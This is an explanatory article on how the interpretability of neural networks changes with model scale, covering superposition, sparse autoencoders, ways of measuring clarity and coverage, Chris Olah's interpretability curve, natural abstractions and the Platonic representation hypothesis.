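# How the interpretability of neural networks changes with scale, and where human comprehension ends

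## What it means to understand a neural network, and how it is measured

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The weights and other stored numbers are the network's parameters. A training procedure sets them automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over a great many examples until the network produces good outputs. Training leaves developers with a very long list of numbers that may classify photographs or continue a text.

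These lists have grown fast, and researchers disagree about how that affects people's ability to read them. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, once drew a curve on which networks become harder to understand as they grow, then easier, then harder again. Some researchers expect growing networks to settle on concepts that people can share, others expect them to exceed human comprehension, and others think size matters less than training and design. All of these claims are about whether "interpretability" goes up or down, but people use the word for at least three different quantities.

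Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares a trained network to software available only as compiled machine instructions, without the source code that a programmer could read. A network never had source code, so the aim is to write something like it after the fact. Olah suspects that any interesting network is harder to reverse-engineer than the core of the Linux operating system, which would make the job extremely hard but not impossible. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every unit at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input they like. The difficulty lies in working out what the numbers mean rather than in getting access to them.

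### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron, or unit, is one component of a network's internal activity. Its activation is a single number that changes with the input. The simplest way to try to understand a network is to look for what raises each neuron's activation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that detect curves at a particular angle. To test this, they generated images that drove a neuron's activation as high as possible, collected the photographs that activated it, drew artificial curves, and rotated images until one neuron stopped responding and the neuron for the next angle responded instead. They also read the weights that built the detector and checked which later neurons used it. Finally, they set the weights by hand, based on their account of how curve detection worked, and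 got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a mention of a particular person. Sometimes a feature has a neuron to itself. More often it corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, and the feature is strong when the activity follows that pattern closely. A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that carries out one computation. In InceptionV1, a car detector combines the outputs of a window detector and a wheel detector to respond to windows above wheels. The weights in that circuit look random until you know which features they connect, and then you can see how they detect a car.

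Researchers have not settled what counts as a feature, and the choice of definition affects the dispute about size. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. If any function of the input is a feature, then arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car" count too. If a feature has to be something people understand, then a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could never count as having found chemistry that is new to us. They leaned towards a third definition, in which a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. This definition allows for unfamiliar concepts, but it assumes that larger networks separate concepts cleanly, which is part of what the rival views dispute.

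Many neurons do not match any single feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to something subtle that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which cannot be considered individually.

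### Superposition

The leading explanation is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions, so that features overlap. (The number of dimensions is the number of independent values in a layer's activity, at most one per neuron.) A network with two neurons and three features shows how it works. Place the directions of features A, B and C in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

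The network stores an input by adding the directions of its active features, each multiplied by the feature's strength. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored point by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. A single active feature of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −½ along each of the other two. A threshold then sets negative readings to zero.

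| Active at strength 1 | Stored point | Readings for A, B, C | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, the scheme works perfectly because the false readings are all negative and the threshold removes them. With two active, the correct features are read at half strength, so a later component that uses only the reading for A cannot distinguish A at full strength alongside B from A at half strength alone. The stored point still holds the information needed to distinguish them. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) use the same three directions for red, green and blue, and note that each point has only one possible origin as long as no more than two colours are present. With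 three colours, different mixtures can land on the same point, as a dark red and a medium salmon do. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that no method can distinguish all three features from none, the case in the last row of the table.

Training produces this arrangement because most features are absent most of the time. Shi and colleagues work out an even smaller case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Each is active with probability p. If the network gives the dimension to one feature and ignores the other, its expected squared error is p. If the features share the dimension, errors arise only when both are active, and the expected error is 2p². When p is 0.01, sharing reduces the expected error from 0.01 to 0.0002. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in small networks trained to represent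 five features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but represented all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90 per cent of the time. Real layers can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In the table's example, neither neuron corresponds to a single feature. The second coordinate goes up for B, goes down for C and does not change for A. With thousands of features, one would expect to find a neuron that fires for both cats and cars. However, Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in toy networks with invented data, and said it was very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

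A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single neuron that either fires or does not. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's word with certainty but otherwise guesses among three, for an average loss (a penalty for uncertain predictions) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss drops to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. For this reason, and after several failed attempts, Bricken and colleagues gave up on building language models whose neurons would each respond to a single feature from the start.

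### Sparse autoencoders

They turned to a tool for taking apart a network that already exists. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the first network's activity as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first layer turns the activity x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, one for each dictionary entry, most of them zero. Its second layer tries to rebuild the activity by adding up the entries' directions d₁, d₂, … in those amounts, plus a constant b:

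x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training reduces both the squared difference between x̂ and x and the sum of the f's, so that the SAE has to describe each input with few entries. The remaining difference is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the dictionary fails to capture. This error can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built dictionaries of up to 34 million entries for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and reported that they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in one layer's activity, which leaves up to 35 per cent unexplained. A dictionary entry is only a candidate for a feature of the network, because the SAE may split one feature into several entries or merge two into one.

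### Clarity, coverage and effort

Bricken and colleagues consider such a decomposition useful if people can say when each feature is active and how it affects later layers, and if the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. The first condition concerns clarity, which is how well a person can say what one neuron or feature represents. The second concerns coverage, which is the share of a model's activity or behaviour that the available explanations account for. Effort, the human or machine work needed to reach a given explanation, also matters, because people will not in practice understand a network if doing so would take ten thousand years of labour.

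Clarity and coverage can change in opposite directions. In a hypothetical case, a team studies a small network and a large one of the same design. The team finds and labels as many features as it can, spending ten minutes on each label, then tests the labels on volunteers.

| | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Features labelled | 800 | 20,000 |
| Volunteers match label to feature correctly | 70% | 90% |
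| Share of activity the labelled features explain | 80% | 40% |
| Hours of labelling | about 130 | about 3,300 |

The large network can represent "dog" and "wolf" separately, where the small one blurred them together, so its labels fit better. But it also represents many rarer things that the team never reached, and the team spent 25 times as many hours to explain half as large a share. The same table could therefore be used to argue that larger networks are more interpretable or less so, depending on whether the measure is how well the labels fit or how much is explained.

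Which quantity matters depends on what the explanation is for. Learning a new concept from a network requires clarity only about that concept, but ruling out a dangerous behaviour requires coverage, since the behaviour may be in the unexplained part. Olah worries that unknown behaviours could appear without warning while superposition remains unresolved. Whether either goal is achievable depends on the effort required. In a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters; the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

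### How researchers measure each one

The most direct test of clarity uses people. Researchers show volunteers inputs that activate a feature and ask them to say what the inputs share, or to pick which new inputs will also activate it. In a blinded version, the volunteers do not know which method or model a feature came from. Such tests can distinguish clarity from coverage. For example, Shi and colleagues cite an improved type of SAE that rebuilt activity more accurately, though human judges found its features no easier to interpret.

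People are slow and a dictionary may have millions of entries, so a language model can do the scoring instead. The model either uses a written description of a feature to predict where in a text the feature will be active, or grades how well the description fits. Templeton and colleagues had a model grade on a scale from 0, where the description is unrelated to the text, to 3, where it cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature. A good score means that the description predicts the feature's activity. It does not mean that the network uses the feature, and it may not even mean that the SAE learned much. In an experiment that Shi and colleagues review, dictionaries partly frozen at or near random starting values scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

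Reconstruction error measures how much of a model's activity a reconstruction misses, usually as the share of variance left unexplained. It takes little compute and is repeatable, but it gives large fluctuations more weight whether or not they affect the output. One sparse autoencoder in the survey, for example, used 593 dictionary entries for a cluster around a direction whose removal barely changed the model's output.

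Removing components tests behaviour more directly. If a feature is labelled as representing Korean text, silencing it should change how the model handles Korean but not French, so removal can show whether a clear label is also accurate. To measure coverage, researchers replace the real activity with the SAE's reconstruction and see how much worse the model predicts. Some compare the result with setting the activity to zero and others with setting it to its average, so their scores are not comparable. Shi and colleagues find the same problem with coverage in general. Published figures for the unexplained part may refer to variance, to the paths of influence that run through the reconstruction error, or to the prompts for which researchers found no satisfying explanation, and these figures cannot be converted into one another.

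Effort has the least settled measure. Papers report hours or computation on whatever hardware was available. The amount of computation can be considerable. One public collection of more than 400 SAEs took over 20 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

### Larger, more capable, trained on more data

Scale can refer to a model's size, meaning its number of parameters, or to the amount of data it is trained on. The two can vary independently, and the computation spent on training rises with both. Capability, or how well a model performs its tasks, usually rises with size. In the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah says that plotting models' size against their loss, with both axes logarithmic, gives a strikingly straight line. But size and capability are distinct, and a small model with better training can outperform a large one. If we compare an old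 small model with a new large one, size, data, design and capability all change at once, so we can't tell which of them made the features clearer or the coverage worse. To isolate the effect of size, we have to vary the number of parameters while keeping the training data and design fixed.

An SAE's dictionary also has a size, which researchers choose separately from the size of the network. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on the same layer of 512 neurons, so the number of available "features" grew 256-fold while the network stayed the same.

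## The view that concepts grow clearer with size and then become alien

Chris Olah drew his curve for a talk around 2017. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained the reasoning behind it in November 2019 in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a forum post that grew out of long exchanges between the two. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Hubinger warned that the post was an interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah replied in the comments that it described them pretty accurately.

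The curve plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is, and neither axis has units. Strength mixes size with capability. Interpretability mostly means clarity, because the argument is about whether people can recognise a network's concepts. For the strongest models, it also reflects how much effort interpretation takes.

### From simple models to alien concepts

The interpretability curve starts high, with simple models. Hubinger's example is linear regression, which has no intermediate representations to decode. It could predict the price of a house by multiplying the floor area by one multiplier and the number of rooms by another, then adding the results. Each multiplier is the amount by which the predicted price changes for one more square metre or one more room.

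As models become more complex, the curve falls. Olah's explanation is that these models lack the capacity to express the concepts their task requires, so they rely on confused concepts that only roughly match the right ones. These substitutes can be much more complicated than the concepts they replace. Suppose the task is to tell whether an odd number of switches in a row of ten are on. A system that can keep a running answer and flip it at every switch that is on needs ten short steps, while a system that can only compare the whole row with stored patterns needs all 512 odd patterns. If it has room for only 100, it will recognize less than a fifth of the odd cases, and anyone reading its list will see 100 unrelated patterns instead of a rule about odd numbers.

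Stronger models have room to represent the right concepts, so they become easier to interpret as they form what Olah calls crisp abstractions. His team found, for instance, that many image networks detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine them into a single dog detector. This takes several layers and spare neurons, and a network without them might have to rely on fur textures, collars and grass. Olah's main evidence that interpretability improves in this way was that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and less accurate image classifier.

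Olah expected interpretability to keep rising until about human-level performance. After that, he thought, models would move on to concepts that are still crisp but no longer human. These alien abstractions would be useful to a system that outperforms people because they capture distinctions people never learned to make. The curve therefore has two low stretches, with different causes. In the valley after the simplest models, the network has no clean concepts, so further study will only describe its muddled concepts more exactly. Past the peak, the network has clean concepts, but people have difficulty learning them.

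### Code as long as the Linux kernel

Olah's optimism depends on an idea of full understanding that Hubinger describes as reverse compilation, or turning a trained network into code that people can understand. That code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah's intuition was that networks learn meaningful features, and that researchers could therefore reach this understanding by inspecting every neuron if they were willing to put in the work.

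*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares networks to compiled software in more detail. The parameters correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. A neuron or feature direction corresponds to a variable. Being able to read the parameters matters because no one can test a network on every input. There are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels. Programs can have just as many possible inputs, but programmers still understand them because the code is a finite description of what the program does.

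But a reader can't understand a line such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y stand for. Olah compares finding features that people can interpret to working out the variables, and it is arguably the central task. The shape of the curve matters so much to him because, in the valley, the network's memory would hold few variables with a stable meaning, and a translation of any length would be hard to read.

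Wei Dai, a computer scientist, asked in a comment on Hubinger's post whether "faithful" meant producing identical outputs for every input or capturing only the important elements. Gabriel Goh, who worked with Olah at OpenAI, answered that identical outputs are nearly impossible because of rounding in computer arithmetic. His working standard was a readable network that could replace the original with no effect on final accuracy. Researchers could round weights and drop those that made no difference, but a readable approximation of the original would not count. This standard is demanding, but two networks can be equally accurate and still behave differently. If each misclassifies 5 per cent of images, and no image is misclassified by both, they disagree on 10 per cent of all images. Someone looking for rare dangerous behaviour would need a stricter test.

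The effort needed for the translation depends partly on repetition. In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that circuits often contain many rotated or otherwise transformed copies of one feature. Someone who understands one copy can then understand the rest, which made the curve detector circuit in InceptionV1 about 50 times simpler. He also thought that assigning a thousand people to audit a network would not be crazy if the stakes were high. Still, the size of modern networks was the objection that worried him most, and he put his optimism at somewhat above 50 per cent. His estimate of the difficulty also seems to have grown over time. In 2019 he used the Linux kernel to illustrate how long the finished code might be, and by 2023 he expected the job to be harder than the kernel.

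### The observations behind the curve

Olah later asked people not to take the curve too seriously. In a reply to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a forum post about whether the curve applies to language models, he wrote that he had meant it as a vague intuition and that it might not be true. He still thought that models in some cases become harder to understand and then easier, and he listed the observations that had given him the idea.

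| Model | Images it learned from | Olah's impression |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Easy to understand |
| One hidden layer | Handwritten digits | Very hard |
| Large convolutional networks | Handwritten digits, or small colour photographs (CIFAR) | Perhaps slightly easier |
| AlexNet | Over a million varied photographs (ImageNet) | Noticeably more interpretable |
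| InceptionV1 | The same photographs | More interpretable still |

A hidden layer lies between the input and the output. Without one, the digit model has one weight for each pair of pixel and digit, and anyone can lay out the weights for "3" as a picture of where ink counts for or against a 3. A convolutional network, the usual design for images at the time, applies the same small detectors at every position in the image.

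Olah described these observations as qualitative, and neither rigorous nor systematic. Another problem is that the data change along with the models in the table. Only the last step, from AlexNet to InceptionV1, compares two strong networks that use the same photographs. InceptionV1 is the clearer of the two, yet it has about a twelfth as many parameters, according to its designers at Google. It is also deeper, more accurate and differently designed, so the comparison could support a link between clarity and capability, or between clarity and design, but not between clarity and the number of parameters. No model in the table is past human level in general, so no observations support the final decline in clarity.

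### Rival explanations

In the same reply, Olah offered several explanations for the pattern and said he suspected a mix of them. The explanations fit the five observations about equally well but lead to different expectations for larger models.

If the original explanation, limited capacity, is right, adding parameters should make concepts clearer even when the training data stay the same, with some concepts becoming clear before others. The forum post's author guessed that GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, was too small to represent "cheese" and the French "fromage" as essentially the same thing, and that a bigger model might do so. The bigger model could still have a muddled version of a rarer concept it had only begun to learn.

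If overfitting is the explanation, the cause lies in the data rather than the model. A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not hold elsewhere. ImageNet is harder and more varied than a set of digits, so training on it should favour general features. Enlarging a network without giving it more varied data should then not make its features clearer, and might make them less clear, since a bigger network can memorise more.

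The best evidence for this explanation comes from *Understanding RL Vision* (Jacob Hilton, Olah and colleagues, 2020), which studied networks that play CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the game's levels at random, so the researchers could train networks of the same design on different numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000. They trained two networks at each setting. Two researchers then judged how many of each network's features they could interpret. They looked for features that responded consistently to the same objects, and checked whether those objects were relevant to the network's estimate of success.

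| Practice levels | Features judged interpretable (average) | New levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each one lasted, using irrelevant background objects to keep track. Hilton and colleagues hypothesised that interpretable features tend to arise when the training examples are diverse enough, but called this highly unproven. The two judges often disagreed, once scoring the same network at 52.5 and 8.75 per cent. They could also partly guess which network they were looking at, and they stopped scoring when the trend seemed clear. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah called the study's finding perhaps the most rigorous result suggesting that better models are more interpretable. It does suggest this if "better" means better at new levels,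 but the networks were all the same size, so it is no evidence that bigger ones are clearer.

The later vision models may also simply have less superposition. Whether larger models would have less still depends on whether the number of neurons or the number of features grows faster. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons and stores 3,000 features, a ratio of three features per neuron. If a network with ten times the neurons stores five times the features, the ratio falls to 1.5. If it stores a hundred times the features, the ratio rises to 30. Olah pointed out in the interview that the number of things worth representing grows along with the capacity to represent them, and said that nobody knew which would grow faster as models became very large. Since superposition blurs neurons rather than features, a sparse autoencoder could also improve clarity in a network of any size.

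These causes may also work together. An overfitted feature responds to very specific cases, so it is almost always inactive, and sharing neurons causes the least interference when features are rarely active. Overfitting could then make a network unreadable by encouraging superposition, even if each feature would make sense on its own. The odd substitutes that weak models use might also encourage superposition. If so, more capacity would help both by removing the substitutes and by leaving fewer features to fit into the available neurons.

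Finally, the pattern might be peculiar to vision models, or to the few that Olah studied, in which case it would not be evidence about larger language models. Olah thought the two cases were quite different, and that superposition was the main factor in language, where features are typically absent much more often than in images.

Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since disputed the role of superposition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* reports his claim that several ordinary and mostly fixable problems caused neurons in early networks to respond to unrelated things, and that most neurons in larger language models have one central concept. This would support the view that concepts at first grow clearer with size. But the audits behind the claim are preliminary, and Mowshowitz thinks some of the excited reactions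 went too far.

### A slope of rising effort

On the last stretch of the curve, concepts could get steadily harder to learn, or they could reach a point beyond which people cannot learn them at all. A commenter on Hubinger's post asked Olah where he would place AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. Olah answered that he could only speculate without studying its internals. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped people could still understand them with effort. In general, he expected that as abstractions became more alien, they would take more and more work to learn but would be extremely useful to anyone who could learn them.

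Olah said that networks trained on ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog, are better than he is at telling the breeds apart, and that he learned which features to look for by studying the networks. He also said that even ordinary vision models contain abstractions that people don't anticipate until they have spent a lot of time working with the models. So a system can have unfamiliar concepts well before it reaches human level in general, and people can sometimes learn those concepts.

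In 2021 Olah was less definite about how interpretability changes with scale. He told 80,000 Hours that there might be a threshold past which a network's thoughts are too alien for people to understand. He also cited a counterargument from a talk by the designer Bret Victor. The mathematician Richard Hamming had suggested that there may be thoughts people cannot think, just as there are sounds they cannot hear. Victor replied that people know about those sounds because they built instruments that make them visible, and that they could build tools for unthinkable thoughts too.

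The analogy only partly supports the slope. An oscilloscope can display an ultrasonic tone because the tone has a simple shape that a picture can preserve. But a concept might be hard to understand because it has too many interacting parts for anyone to keep in mind at once, and a tool that removed some of those parts would display a different concept. Hubinger suggested assisting the reader with AI systems, in which case the curve might level off or keep rising.

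Even a gradual increase in difficulty can stop people from understanding a network in practice. If a specialist needed a week to learn each unfamiliar concept, they could learn any particular one, but learning 10,000 would take one person more than 190 years.

### Small language models

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, doubts that the valley exists, at least for language. In an exchange reproduced in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, Nanda points out that transformers, the design behind modern language models, are easier to interpret when they have a single layer than when they are large. Olah had found the opposite for images, where tiny networks are very hard to interpret. Nanda concluded that the diagram differs for the two kinds of network.

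The post's author replied that the observation could still fit the curve, since one-layer transformers might belong with the simple models on the left and the largest language models might not have crossed the valley yet. One commenter went further, suggesting that the simple peak was something like a model that only counts which words occur, and that every model since has gone deeper into the valley. This defence is possible, but it makes the curve very hard to test. Without an independent way to tell where the valley ends, the curve fits whether larger models turn out clearer (they have left the valley) or less clear (they are still in it). Nanda's version is a weaker claim and fits the existing observations at least as well.

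Another commenter proposed changing the vertical axis to the total amount of capability that people understand. Suppose researchers understand 9 of the 10 things a tiny transformer can do, and 100 of the 1,000 things a large one can do. The share they understand falls from 90 to 10 per cent, but the total rises. That is progress for someone who wants to learn from networks, but an auditor now faces 900 unexplained abilities instead of one. The new axis also removes the peak at the left of the curve, because the simplest models have few abilities to understand. A valley on this axis would require people to understand fewer abilities in a medium-sized model than in a small one, which is a stronger claim than Olah made.

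### Human level is not one point

The curve peaks at about human-level performance, which assumes that a model reaches that level in all areas at once. The same post acknowledges this problem, noting that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, was already superhuman in some respects but not human-level overall. The problem also applies to Olah's dog-breed example, since a single classifier could have familiar concepts for everyday objects and unfamiliar ones for terriers, while still relying on a mix of substitutes for clear concepts in some other category.

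If so, each of a model's abilities has its own position on the curve, and a figure for the whole model is an average that depends on how much weight each ability gets. Alien concepts can then appear in one area while confused ones persist in another, so there may never be the reassuring period suggested by the original drawing, when the confused concepts have gone and the alien ones have not yet arrived.

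### Familiar concepts that are hard to find

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised a different problem when he reviewed Hubinger's post a little over a year after it appeared. Even if a network uses concepts that people would find easy to understand, those concepts may be hard to recover from its weights. Filan noted that people easily understand each other's concepts, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover those concepts in detail from the brain's wiring and chemistry. The curve could still be correct, but its peak would show only where concepts are easiest to learn once someone has found them. Finding them may be no easier there than anywhere else.

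Olah responded to the comparison with neuroscience by arguing that networks are much easier to examine than brains. Researchers have full access to a network, and a vision network repeats the same detectors across the image, so it may have 10,000 times fewer distinct neurons than a comparable biological one. Filan acknowledged that Olah's team had by then explained some of the internals of vision networks, but the team had inspected neurons and weights by hand, and he did not expect that method to work at larger scales.

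Filan also questioned how close the concepts in image classifiers are to human ones. When researchers search widely enough for the image that activates a neuron most strongly, they get bizarre pictures that don't look like anything. He took this as a sign that people do not fully understand what those neurons represent. He saw Go as a fair test of whether people can learn from a network's internals. Players had learned a great deal from Go programs' moves and their estimates of who is winning, but Filan didn't know of anyone who had learned something new about the game by looking inside the programs.

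Olah's later writing has moved towards the problem of finding and assembling concepts. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) treats superposition as the first obstacle to overcome and scalability as a later one. In *The Next Five Hurdles*, part of a July 2024 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, he recalled that he would have ranked the two in that order a year earlier. He described scalability as the question of what to do with a very large model even after researchers have broken it down into understandable pieces. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* also quotes him as saying that a large fraction of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". If so, a network could consist largely of crisp concepts, as the curve predicts for strong models, while people remained unable to detect most of them.

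## The view that capable systems converge on concepts people can share

Olah expected his curve to fall again because models that outperform people would form concepts people lack. A rival view is that this decline is very far off or will never come. On this view, some ways of dividing the world into concepts fit its structure better than others, any system that learns enough about the world will find them, and people have already found many. A stronger network would then have more precise versions of familiar concepts, plus some new ones that people could learn much as students learn the concept of entropy.

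Some everyday evidence suggests that capable systems converge on concepts people can share. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) note in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could refer to before they heard it. Trained networks contain a lot of structure that people recognise, and language models use some of the same features for a concept in different languages. Researchers can also graft parts of one network onto another, which should fail if each network's concepts were unique to it. But people share the same basic brain structure, and most networks learn from text and photographs that people made, so these observations can't show that the world alone causes the agreement, or that the agreement would persist in a system that knew much more than people do.

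### Concepts that any observer can recover

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, is the main proponent of the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that a wide variety of minds in the same environment will come to use approximately the same concepts. His work with David Lorell gives part of this idea a mathematical form. They study latents, which are variables that a model uses to explain its observations without observing them directly, such as the temperature of a gas. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

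- **Mediation.** Anyone who knows the latent learns nothing further about one observation from the others. The latent screens them off from each other.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation is enough to work out the latent.

Suppose a machine prints cards in pairs. It picks red or blue at random, prints both cards in that colour, and then prints a separate random number on each. The colour is a natural latent because either card reveals it and, once someone knows it, seeing one card doesn't help them guess the other. A complete description of the left card, including its number, also meets the second condition, but it isn't a natural latent because the right card doesn't reveal the left card's number.

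Suppose Alice and Bob predict the cards equally well. Alice thinks in terms of colour, while Bob uses a different variable that also screens the cards off from each other. If Bob's variable did not determine the colour, at least one of its values would leave both red and blue possible. Given that value, Bob could infer from a red left card that the right card was red too, so the variable would not screen the cards off from each other. Bob's variable must therefore determine the colour, however strange it is.

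Wentworth and Lorell prove this in general. They also prove that Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. Bob could use either the left card or the right card as his variable, so Alice's latent must be computable from each card alone.

The result still holds when its conditions are only approximately met, which is necessary for it to apply outside card games. In one of their examples, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost determines which side came up more often in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias also nearly determines the first batch's majority, leaving at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

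In the dispute about alien concepts, the theorem's assumptions matter as much as its conclusion. Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the observations in question. A system that outperforms people does so partly by predicting things they can't, and the theorem doesn't cover those predictions. If a person's concept is natural, the machine's variables determine it, but those variables may also contain much that the person has no concept for. Translating them into the person's concept might still require an enormous lookup table, because the theorem doesn't limit how complex the translation can be.

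Natural latents do not always exist, either. If the printer matched the two colours only nine times in ten, no variable would meet both conditions exactly. Where natural latents exist, Wentworth and Lorell expect learning systems to use them, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that screens the observations off from one another and the largest that can be worked out from each observation. That would make it useful to a system that has limited capacity or has to cope with missing inputs. They offer this argument as an intuition, not a theorem.

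### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known empirical case for convergence rests on comparisons between networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks learn to represent the reality that produces them.

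They give three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer representations to choose from. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, and they suggest that this tendency grows with the number of parameters. This fits Olah's account of the valley, since there is little reason to expect makeshift substitutes for the right concepts to match from one network to the next.

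They also prove a version for an idealised world. Take a network that learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, its best solution makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is how often they occur together. If chance alone would bring them together 1 per cent of the time and they actually coincide 4 per cent of the time, the similarity is log 4. A network trained on images and one trained on text would reach the same similarities, provided that every event has exactly one image and one description. Real captions do not work like that, since thousands of different photographs fit the words "a small bird on a branch".

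Huh and colleagues measured alignment in real networks by comparing nearest neighbours. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly. If three of the ten match, that image and caption score 0.3. The alignment of the two models is the average score over all pairs. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01.

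Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to one another. Alignment between vision and language models rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text. However, it reached only 0.16, which means that even the best-aligned pairs shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

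### What survived the re-tests

Some of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that several common measures give higher scores to networks with more dimensions per layer, even on random data. Deeper networks also score higher by chance, because researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that the pairs no longer matched, repeated the comparison, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

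The results weakened most for measures of overall geometry. For one such measure, the correlation between alignment and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the nearest-neighbour measure it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely vision and language models agree in a larger collection of items. With only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car image may be any other vehicle, because nothing more similar is available. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the vision model could find a car in the same pose, while the language model found a caption about the same make of car, and these were usually different items. Alignment between a vision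 model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the researchers widened the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable, so the models do share broad categories.

Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including many newer than those in the original study. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than guessing their average for every model would have. The trend partly continued on two older tests of language modelling and common sense, where recent models score close to the maximum.

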